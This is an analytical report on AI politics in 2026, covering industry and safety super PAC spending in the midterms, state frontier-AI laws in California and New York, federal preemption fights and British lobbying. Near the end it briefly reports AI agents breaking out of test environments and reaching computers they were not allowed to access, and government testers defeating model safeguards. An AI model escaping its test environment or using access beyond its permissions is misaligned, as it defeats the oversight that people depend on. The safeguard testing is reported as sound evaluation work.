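The two groups that attacked the industry's allies together claim 11 wins from 11 attempts. Both attacked Husted, so 10 people lost.

Leading the Future's record depends on which races count as competitive. Hashim includes only Graham's Senate race in South Carolina, and White lists the group's $509,000 for Buckhout as primary spending. Leading the Future also backed winners in safe seats and helped Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, defeat Singer, whom Public First supported.

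All three records look very different once one knows the candidates' parties. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. In Gage's account of these groups, Democrats won all 17 races against Republicans, whichever side the AI money was on, so party labels alone would have predicted those results.

Ricketts's race is consistent with the pattern because his opponent in Nebraska was an independent. Public First spent only $263,000 on him, all in the primary, while Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his opponent in the general election.

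The 11-for-11 record is therefore weak evidence that the attacks worked. The Democratic wave cannot explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, the Los Angeles Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance attacked, but many other things could have decided that one race. Researchers could compare Republicans whom these groups attacked with other Republicans whose seats forecasters had rated equally safe in the summer. If both sets lost by similar margins, the attacks probably did little.

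### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals for the midterms range from about $72 million to $250 million, mostly because they cover different things.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $72.3 million | AI-focused super PACs, by Transformer's count on 6 November |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races, by White's count |
| $112 million | Crypto and AI super PACs together, general election only |
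| $250 million | Crypto and AI super PACs together, including primaries |

The second figure appears in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and the third in *Election results* (White). The largest total is mostly crypto money. White gives $170 million for crypto, and adding $79 million for AI makes $249 million, so quoting $250 million as AI spending overstates it roughly threefold.

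Counts of AI money alone differ because trackers include different groups and use filings from different dates. Even for one candidate, Graham, estimates of AI money range from $3.2 million in Transformer's tracker to $4.8 million in press reports. The overall counts also leave out most of what nonprofits such as Public First Action spend on issue advertising, and they are much lower than the amount the groups had raised by July, which CNBC put at more than $200 million.

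The $72.3 million was about 2 per cent of the $3.69 billion that outside groups spent on congressional races in 2026, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). It probably did not decide many general elections, but it could still have had a large effect on other politicians because it came with a clear demand on one subject.

### Whether politicians avoided AI safety

The most direct report of deterrence is third-hand. *The Influence Machine* cites a post on the LessWrong forum by someone who had heard from AI policy contacts in Washington that advisers were telling members of Congress not to take positions in favour of AI safety. The contacts are anonymous, and the members may have ignored the advice. But Leading the Future plainly wanted to deter politicians from taking such positions. According to the Bores campaign, its founders said publicly that they wanted to "make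 an example" of him.

A clearer case of influence involves Val Hoyle, a Democratic representative from Oregon. After an affiliate of Leading the Future disclosed $275,555 of spending to support her, her team distanced her from the group. Shortly after a reporter asked Leading the Future for comment, Hoyle issued a new statement saying she refused "to ignore industry", according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*. Hoyle seems to have worried both about looking too close to the group and about offending it. The episode doesn't show that her votes on AI will change.

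Many other politicians were not scared off. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI. El-Sayed won, although a conservative pro-AI group spent about $1 million supporting his opponent. Lasher endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" after beating Bores. But a list of outspoken politicians can't show whether others were deterred from giving speeches or introducing bills.

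Brad Carson of Public First told CNBC that he had seen more AI bills and more discussion of AI in Congress. This suggests that the threats did not stop legislators from discussing AI or introducing bills, though there might have been even more bills without the threats. AI models were also becoming visibly more dangerous, which gave legislators a strong reason to act.

Leading the Future made its own threat less clear by giving $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. It also opposed Bores over the strong version of the RAISE Act but supported the weaker version that became law. Legislators might conclude that they can regulate AI if they accept changes the industry wants, or that the group mostly gives money to candidates who were going to win anyway.

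Public First tries to reduce the fear. Carson told NOTUS that candidates should not have to worry that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep" if they raise AI policy. Public First can ease that worry without winning every race. A state legislator who expects a $10 million attack may give up on an AI bill, but might carry on if they also expect $10 million of help. Bores had that help and lost, so some legislators may think the protection is not good enough. Carson says he would "welcome another fight like Bores" because it drew attention to AI safety, while Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology industry group, dismisses this as spin, according to an article that Encode posted.

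On the evidence so far, industry money probably made some members more cautious in late 2025 and early 2026, when it looked overwhelming and few people opposed it. The effect was too small to keep AI safety out of the campaign, and it should be smaller now. Hashim expects members to fear industry super PACs less after November. Even misleading election results can reduce that fear, because a threat depends on how powerful politicians believe the group is.

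### Backlash against industry money

Donors and OpenAI employees turned against Leading the Future before the election results went against it. The group reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Hashim and Irwin report that Ron Conway, a Democratic donor, regretted giving to it, according to his spokesman, and that Greg Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

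This backlash may weaken the group more than losing in South Carolina did. Politicians thinking about 2028 need to know how much the group can spend then, and the $20 million it has left is much less frightening than $140 million. But Leading the Future says it is committed to several elections, and a few rich donors could replenish its funds in a day.

Opponents raised money in response, and by Transformer's count, groups that favour AI safety or oppose the industry spent $44.4 million, against $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October Guardrails Action, a progressive group, warned politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules. Legislators who face threats from both sides may as well vote for what they believe is right.

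There is less evidence that industry support loses a candidate votes. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won, but Democrats who had no such nickname to use also won. AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million on Illinois's Democratic primaries in March and mostly lost, according to the reporter Matt Brown's *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (2026). They may have lost because they picked weaker candidates.

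In April the Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organisations asked several Democrats, including Gomez and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, to reject Leading the Future's endorsement (Tech Oversight Project, *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs*, 2026). Gomez lost in November. Gottheimer, who received more than $500,000 of support from crypto and AI super PACs, easily held his safe seat.

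Money from the safety side can annoy voters too. Bores's opponents used Public First's support to accuse him of serving billionaires, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Gifts made directly to a campaign attract less attention, and the candidate decides how to spend them. By the end of March, Anthropic employees had made 302 such donations worth more than $880,000. But donors who want to frighten or reassure other politicians need their spending to be noticed, so some backlash is hard to avoid.

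### Does backing mostly Democrats make AI safety partisan?

The best-known champions of AI safety in these elections were Democrats, as were nearly all the winners backed by AI safety donors. Republicans could come to see the cause as a way to fund Democrats. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that groups sceptical of AI spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

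This could make it harder to pass a bill in the new Congress, where Democrats will probably need the votes of at least four Republican senators. Suppose eight Republican senators are open to a bill on mandatory testing, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of supporting it. The chance that at least four support it is 64 per cent. If partisan resentment lowers each senator's chance to 40 per cent, the chance of getting at least four falls to 41 per cent. Electing one more champion to the House could hardly make up for that drop.

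Politicians have already begun to divide over AI. Rouhandeh describes a Newsweek scorecard that rates members of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). On data centres, Republicans average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, though the parties overlap more on AI as a whole. In September Trump called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy". Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that his administration has also attacked effective altruism, the movement to which many AI safety donors belong, for spreading "doom".

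Voters are less divided. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 17 per cent of Trump's voters thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, the same share as among Kamala Harris's voters. A Republican who supports AI safety might therefore be defying Trump, but would not be defying Republican voters.

Public First responds by supporting candidates from both parties. It spent on Singer against Moskowitz, a Democrat, and gave De La Cruz more than $1 million, so Republicans can't fairly call it an arm of the Democratic Party. But four of the five main Republicans it supported lost, so the strategy has produced few new Republican allies. Public First also now has to lobby Moskowitz, who is in the majority, after spending against him.

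The plan was more reasonable than the results suggest. New district boundaries favoured Republicans in Marques's Alabama seat, for example, and nobody could be sure in the spring that Democrats would win there. Public First could still have reduced the risk by looking for open Republican primaries in very safe seats, where the nominee would probably have won the general election even in such a bad year for the party.

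Public First does not control the other groups on its side. One of them, Tomorrow Together, has Rob Flaherty, who worked on Harris's 2024 campaign, among its leaders, and all six of its targets were Republicans. Gage describes its faction as wanting Democrats to be the party that stands up to the AI industry. If the faction succeeds, Democrats may have a reason to pass strict laws when they control the presidency and both chambers. Until then, its efforts make Republican votes harder to get, and Democrats would probably need a few of those votes even with that control.

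Leading the Future had a similar problem. In 2025 a White House official warned its donors to think twice, because the group's support for both parties might help Democrats win Congress. Hashim and Irwin think it later alienated its Democratic donors by making partisan moves, as Fairshake had done, and they expect it to be much more partisan in 2028. AI could therefore divide the parties even if safety donors give equally to both.

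The risk of partisanship is a reason to spend part of the money on Republicans while still supporting Democrats. For the next two years, the Republicans who matter most are already in office. Helping one of them win a primary after voting for an AI bill might do more than trying to elect a new one, because colleagues considering the same vote would be watching.

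## AI bills passed, weakened and blocked through lobbying

California and New York passed the first American laws on frontier AI after small advocacy groups lobbied sitting legislators. In both states, the governor would not accept the strict bill legislators first passed, and the final law was much weaker. Lobbying also helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. In Britain, a group with about three parliamentary staff has won the support of more than 100 lawmakers, but the country has not yet adopted the binding rules the group wants.

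### What AI companies and safety groups spend

US law requires companies and groups that lobby the federal government to report their spending every quarter. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023, and Anthropic reported $280,000. By the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI was spending at about 16 times its 2023 rate and Anthropic at about 22 times. Meta spends more than $20 million a year on lobbying across all subjects.

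Federal lobbying reports list the subjects a company lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each or which side it took. Anthropic has lobbied for tighter limits on chip exports and for some safety rules, so not all of its spending went toward opposing regulation. The reports also leave out most lobbying in state capitals, where the fights over the California and New York bills took place.

Safety groups lobby on a much smaller scale. With the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees, ControlAI's American operation briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 offices in about nine months, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* If each full-time post costs $250,000 a year, which is a guess, staffing costs $300,000 a year. OpenAI would spend about $4.1 million on lobbying in a year at its first-quarter rate.

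Britain's published records of ministers' meetings also show the imbalance. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its allies, and roughly one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that works with ControlAI, but anyone can check these counts against the government's records.

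### California's veto and its narrower law

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California Senate in February 2024. Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund were among its sponsors, which in California can be outside groups that help write a bill and lobby for it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

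Wiener made those changes in August, dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting the attorney general's power to seek penalties from a careless developer before any harm had occurred. The bill then passed easily, by about 30 votes to 9 in the Senate.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and applied regardless of whether a model was being used for something risky. California's legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both chambers, but they have not done so since about 1980.

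Newsom also asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to suggest a better approach. In their final report, in June 2025, they favoured more disclosure by developers, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, and saw a role for outside checks. Wiener used much of this in his next bill, SB 53, which made it harder for Newsom to object.

Encode sponsored the new bill together with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, according to an official analysis from the California Legislature (2025). Anthropic endorsed it. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but Wiener gave these up before the final vote. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law firm Goodwin calls the vetoed bill "a stricter version of the new law" in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on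 Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and the difference is large:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million a year |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and follow it |
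| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

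SB 1047 would have let the state punish a developer for releasing a model that was too dangerous, whereas SB 53 mainly requires developers to explain how they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and then to do what they said. SB 53 also has smaller fines, with a maximum of $1 million (BillTrack50, 2025). Under SB 1047, a developer that used $1 billion of computing to train a model could have faced a first fine of up to $100 million.

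Most leading developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 changed less than its list of duties suggests. But companies can no longer quietly drop their frameworks, and they can now be fined for violating them. By February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had alleged that OpenAI broke the law and could owe millions, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. The law will achieve little if the attorney general never acts on such complaints.

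The legislature supported both bills about equally. The final Senate vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), almost the same as SB 1047's. Voters had already given Democrats more than two-thirds of both chambers, so a donor who helped elect another friendly legislator in November 2024 would have added a vote that neither bill needed. The obstacle was Newsom, whom voters had re-elected in 2022 and who could not run for governor again. Until his term ended, supporters could get a law only by writing one he would sign.

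SB 1047 probably wasn't a wasted effort. The expert group existed because Newsom had vetoed the bill and wanted to show that he took the subject seriously. The fight over SB 1047 may also have made a disclosure law look moderate. But its supporters can't show that Newsom would have rejected SB 53 if they had proposed it first. If he would have signed it in 2024, California would have had the same law a year earlier.

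### How New York's RAISE Act shrank

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign it, which gave the industry six months to lobby her.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists argued for uniform rules across states and wanted New York's law to look more like California's. Hochul first proposed replacing the whole bill with a nearly verbatim copy of California's SB 53, and for a time treated this as her best offer, according to City & State (2025). She reportedly threatened a veto if the sponsors refused, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

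The sponsors won back some of what they had lost. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it in the new year. The state Senate passed the agreed amendments 58 to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), and Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026.

| | As passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million a year |
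| Models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer may not release them | No ban on release |
| Safety plans | Publish and follow | Publish and follow, in terms close to California's |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences |
| Supervision | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office |

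The final law also has no third-party audits or whistleblower protections, though MultiState says earlier drafts had both. The switch from spending to revenue matters for companies that have not yet sold much. A start-up could spend $2 billion of its investors' money on a very capable model and escape the main duties because it has no product. The June bill would have covered it as soon as its spending passed the threshold.

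Bores said that the sponsors had "raised the floor for what AI safety legislation can look like". They did raise it above SB 53, since developers have to report incidents in three days instead of 15 and New York gets an office that can build up expertise. But they lost two parts of the bill that legislators had passed, the ban on dangerous releases and nine-tenths of the maximum fine.

The gain for the country is even smaller, because the largest developers already had to comply with SB 53 from January 2026. New York's law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, mainly requires faster reports and adds a second group of officials to read them. That is a modest gain for a year of work by two legislators and their allies, although New York would also still have a law if California weakened or repealed its own.

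Bores kept negotiating even after Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would try to keep him out of Congress. Trump signed an order against state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the bill. These political threats may have influenced Hochul, who was up for re-election in 2026, but her first offer was so close to what the industry's lobbyists had asked for that their arguments are enough to explain it.

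California's compromise also limited what New York could get. Once SB 53 was law, lobbyists could ask Governor Hochul for consistency with it, which sounds more reasonable than asking for weaker rules. A group that accepts a weak law in the first state should therefore expect the same text in the next one.

### The ban on state laws that Congress keeps rejecting

The largest technology companies supported the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House passed in May 2025. If the ban had become law, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act could have worked as intended. Opponents of the ban included 40 state attorneys general, many Republican governors, children's safety groups and musicians who feared losing state protection against AI copies of their voices. AI safety groups were a small part of this coalition.

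The result was less certain than the 99–1 vote to remove the ban on 1 July suggests. The ban was in a budget bill, so its supporters needed only a simple majority, and Republicans had 53 senators. Even if every Democrat voted to remove it, four Republicans would have had to join them.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, home of the country music industry, had agreed with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on children and artists. When she withdrew from the deal, the ban's supporters gave up, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The final count is therefore weak evidence of how many senators would have accepted a compromise.

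Transformer reported on 3 December that the attempt to put preemption into the defence bill had failed. Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order on 11 December, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. Bloomberg quoted a person close to the White House as saying that the venture capital firm a16z "helped guide the administration on what to put in" the order.

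The firm had lost in Congress but could still get an executive order from the president. An order is weaker than a statute because it can't cancel a state law, so the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that each law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since that month and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

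By June 2026, supporters of preemption were offering much more in return. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer groups objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours.

| Attempt | What states would lose | What supporters offered in return | Result |
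|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Power to regulate AI for ten years | No federal safety rules | Senate removed it |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | Power to enforce many AI laws | No agreed federal safety rules | Left out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Any law that a court strikes down, and perhaps some federal money | No federal safety rules | In force |
| House draft, June 2026 | Power over AI development for three years | Regular audits of four frontier developers | Not law |

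Wiener had given up audits to get SB 53 passed, and the RAISE Act's sponsors had lost them too. A year later, audits were back in a federal draft that Obernolte, a Republican, had helped to write. This was partly because AI models had become more dangerous and voters more worried. But Obernolte would have had little need to offer audits if the ban had passed in 2025, so the people who blocked it deserve some of the credit.

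Congress had still not passed preemption of state AI laws by December 2026, and the Democratic majorities taking office in January make preemption without federal safety rules very unlikely. The remaining danger is that safety groups accept too little in return for preemption, such as a deal that applies SB 53's disclosure rules nationwide but bans stronger state laws. States would then be unable to act if disclosure was not enough.

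Elections affected this fight mostly by deciding who was in the Senate when the ban came up. Blackburn had won her seat in 2018 and again in 2024, and neither win was due to AI safety donors. Public First Action began supporting her only after the fight, when she was running for governor of Tennessee, so its money can't explain what she did, though it may encourage other Republicans to do the same.

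### ControlAI and the British Parliament

ControlAI began contacting British lawmakers in late 2024 without knowing any of them. At each briefing, its staff asked the lawmaker to sign a public statement, published on its *Campaign Statement* page, calling on Britain to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise in its manifesto and has not kept it, but the pledge gave lobbyists a commitment to hold the government to.

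By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 lawmakers had signed, 93 of them from the Commons or Lords and 32 from the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI says about half of the politicians it met who were not already supporters went on to sign. The group's larger published figures also cover other countries. For example, the 279 lawmakers in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea 2026) include people ControlAI briefed in Canada and Germany.

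Three people gathered these signatures quickly, at about 31 per person per year, not counting the rest of ControlAI's staff. But politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email, and there was no comparison group. Signing is also easy for a backbencher because the statement repeats the government's own manifesto.

Other British campaigns show that a list of supporters can achieve little by itself. Zero Hour, which wants a law on climate and nature, gained the support of 246 parliamentarians in five and a half years without getting its bill passed. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005, was much more successful. It got 412 MPs to sign a motion for a climate law, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years into the campaign.

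The Big Ask also got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, so ministers could see that voters cared. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 e-mails, but lgonza estimates that these brought in only 5 to 10 of ControlAI's supporters.

About half of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster are MPs, and they make up roughly 7 per cent of the House of Commons. One of them, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, worked with ControlAI to draft a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on protecting essential services. The clause would have let ministers take power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency that posed a "catastrophic risk", according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Ministers would have had to explain each shutdown to Parliament within seven days.

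MPs debated the clause on 16 June along with many others. In *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Kelly (2026) reports that members of the House of Lords were still asking for an AI "kill switch" in September. Sobel also introduced a separate bill to ban superintelligent AI, and more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter supporting it. The government refused to support the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). This refusal mattered more than the signatures because a backbencher's bill rarely becomes law without the government's help.

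### What the British government did instead

The government was not idle in the second half of 2026, however. Andy Burnham had become prime minister that summer, without a general election, and gave the AI minister a seat at cabinet meetings. Several other changes followed:

- On 7 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological risks and the other on responding when AI agents cause serious incidents (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*).
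- On 12 October the government said it might strengthen the cyber bill to deal with loss of control over AI, for example by having organisations report near misses (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).
- Later that month it proposed its own clause. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make developers run tests and penalise those that refuse.
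- On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The government's budget had added £500 million for testing frontier models and for defence against cyberattacks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

The October clause is the most important of these if Smith describes it correctly. Smith opposes the clause and makes it sound much broader than Narayan's statement did, so its real reach is uncertain. The bill had not become law by the end of November. Earlier that month, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed powers that Britain still lacked, including a legal right to examine models and a power to stop dangerous ones.

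Britain still has no law devoted to frontier AI, and the government wants an international agreement before it writes one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting for the agreement could delay the promised rules for years, since an effective one would need Trump's support.

The summer's AI incidents are a simpler explanation for the government's move than ControlAI's lobbying. AI agents broke out of test environments and reached computers they were not supposed to access, in one case at Britain's own AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government. Narayan gave the incidents as the reason for acting, and a cyber bill already in Parliament was the obvious place for new powers. ControlAI's supporters can still point out that the government chose to amend the same bill as Sobel had, and that it began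 to talk about loss of control after ControlAI had spent almost two years explaining it to lawmakers.

ControlAI probably made the response somewhat faster, or made ministers more willing to mention loss of control in public. It had already briefed the prime minister's office and helped to write a clause, the kind of preparation Kingdon recommends in his theory of policy windows. Nobody can tell whether ministers used the briefing or the clause. The institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists inside government, is at least as likely to have changed ministers' minds. It briefed Burnham on the growing risks before he announced his November plans.

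### Whether small groups won, and who let them in

Safety groups did best when trying to block a measure. Keeping preemption out of the 2025 budget bill left California free to pass SB 53 less than three months later and New York free to pass its own law in December. Even if this only delayed a defeat, the delay was valuable because it gave states time to pass laws and the next federal offer was better. But the groups won as part of a coalition, and its governors, attorneys general and musicians had far more influence over Republican senators than AI researchers did. A safety group therefore deserves credit only for what it added to the coalition.

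Groups that wanted new rules usually got a law or a promise without its most demanding part. Developers in California and New York have to publish plans and report incidents, but neither state can stop a release under these laws just because a model is too dangerous. Donors who think disclosure is most of what matters can count this as a success for very little money, but it is close to a failure for those who think only a power to halt dangerous models would prevent a catastrophe.

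Each campaign also relied on legislators whom its supporters had not needed to elect. Wiener brought back a bill after a veto, which many legislators would not have done. Bores and Gounardes could have accepted Hochul's first offer but did not. Without legislators like these, the groups would have had good draft bills but no one in office to fight for them.

This makes lobbying look cheaper than it is. The groups paid for drafting, meetings and letters, but voters, parties and other donors had already funded the sponsors' election campaigns. A group in a state where no legislator cares about AI would first have to persuade or elect one, and its costs could be many times higher. The lobbying budget for SB 53 is therefore a poor guide to what it would cost to pass the same law in, say, Ohio.

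California has 120 legislators and New York has 213, and a group needs only one or two who are willing to do the work of sponsoring a bill. Safety groups could probably have found a sponsor in either state without Wiener or Bores, though perhaps not one as persistent, so these bills don't show that donors should have spent more on electing sponsors. Electing a friendlier governor would have changed more, but a campaign for governor of California can cost over $100 million, and the winner has to deal with hundreds of other issues.

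A bill's sponsor can also leave the legislature. Wiener's election to Congress may give AI safety a champion there, but it removes California's most experienced AI legislator just as someone needs to watch how the state enforces SB 53. Safety groups in California now have to find a successor, and the cheapest way would be to lobby someone already in the legislature.

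## Government action that followed research and expert advice

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That threshold comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and researchers had helped to put it there. Trump revoked the order eight months before Newsom signed SB 53, but legislators in both states used the threshold in their own laws.

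### How 10²⁶ became a legal threshold

Biden's order required the Commerce Department to make companies report on any model above the threshold that they were training or planned to train. Companies had to explain how they protected each model from theft and hand over their safety test results. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. A Longterm Wiki entry summarising a law firm's analysis calls these direct obligations on private companies unprecedented. They were a small part of the order. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* counted 150 requirements in it, mostly tasks for federal agencies.

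Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a piece of text it learns from). A model with 1 trillion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁶, operations. That would take about four months on 25,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second. GPT-4, the best public model at the time, had probably needed about a fifth as many operations, so the threshold was just above the models that already existed.

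This number appeals to regulators because a company knows it before training starts, whereas nobody can test what a model can do until it exists. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that Markus Anderljung and colleagues at think tanks, universities and AI companies published in July 2023, gave 10²⁶ as an example of a threshold a government might set. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had also told Congress that year that companies should have to report large training runs. The order followed in October.

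Accounts of RAND's role differ. A news report from December 2023, reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role* (2023), calls RAND's researchers "a driving force" behind the reporting requirements. A hostile letter to Matheny from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) says he admitted, days before Biden signed the executive order, that RAND had helped the White House draft it. The letter adds that a RAND spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

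Biden would probably have signed some AI order without RAND. ChatGPT had made AI a major political issue, and seven companies had already made voluntary safety promises to the White House in July. The researchers more plausibly decided how the reporting requirement worked, including which models it covered. Without them, Biden might have settled for more voluntary promises.

Their influence also drew criticism. RAND had taken more than $15 million that year from a group funded by a Facebook co-founder, and the Senate letter accused it of an "outsized role" in an order that protected established AI companies. Ben Buchanan, an academic who became Biden's AI adviser, faced similar criticism and replied that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.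 Politicians who dislike the results of research can treat it as lobbying when donors with a cause pay for it.

### What survived the revocation

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so within hours of taking office, less than 15 months after it was issued. Three days after the repeal, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finished it. The first publicly known model above the threshold was probably xAI's Grok 3, which appeared in February 2025, shortly after the reporting duty ended.

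| Part of Biden's policy | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Duty to report large training runs | Ended, with no federal replacement |
| Threshold of 10²⁶ operations | California and New York use it in their laws |
| AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department | Trump's officials renamed it in June 2025 and narrowed its work |
| Government testing before release | Continued through voluntary agreements, then the 2026 framework |

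The parts that survived placed little burden on AI companies or had been taken up by institutions outside the White House. Better research would not have saved the reporting requirement, because Trump objected to the policy itself. A statute would have been much harder to repeal, but Congress had not passed one.

Even in state law, the threshold may not last. Better chips and algorithms can make compute thresholds obsolete, as LawAI, a legal research group, warned in its comments on the draft report by California's AI experts. On the day Trump revoked the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled some of the best American ones. Training its base model had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, 3 per cent of the threshold. SB 53 requires a state department to review its definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. Trump's 2026 order avoids the problem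 by having the National Security Agency (NSA) measure how good a model is at hacking.

### Britain's AI institute

Britain hired researchers to test models inside government. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, a 2021 paper by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, had argued that governments need their own capacity to measure AI systems. In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models. Ministers chose Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth, a technology investor, had just written an essay urging AI companies to slow down. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, at a summit at Bletchley Park.

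It is hard to say how much the 2021 paper contributed to this. Sunak had met the heads of the leading AI companies in May and wanted Britain to host the first international summit on AI safety, so he needed something to announce. He could have announced a committee, but the government set up an institute with a budget of about £66 million a year, enough to hire people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Congress gave the institute's American counterpart up to $10 million in 2024.

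The institute depends on the companies for access to their models. Several promised at Bletchley to let governments test new models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet done so. By the end of 2024 the institute had tested new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. A year later it reported that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Its experts needed about seven hours to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for a model released six months earlier. Companies can use such results to fix their models, but no British law requires them to.

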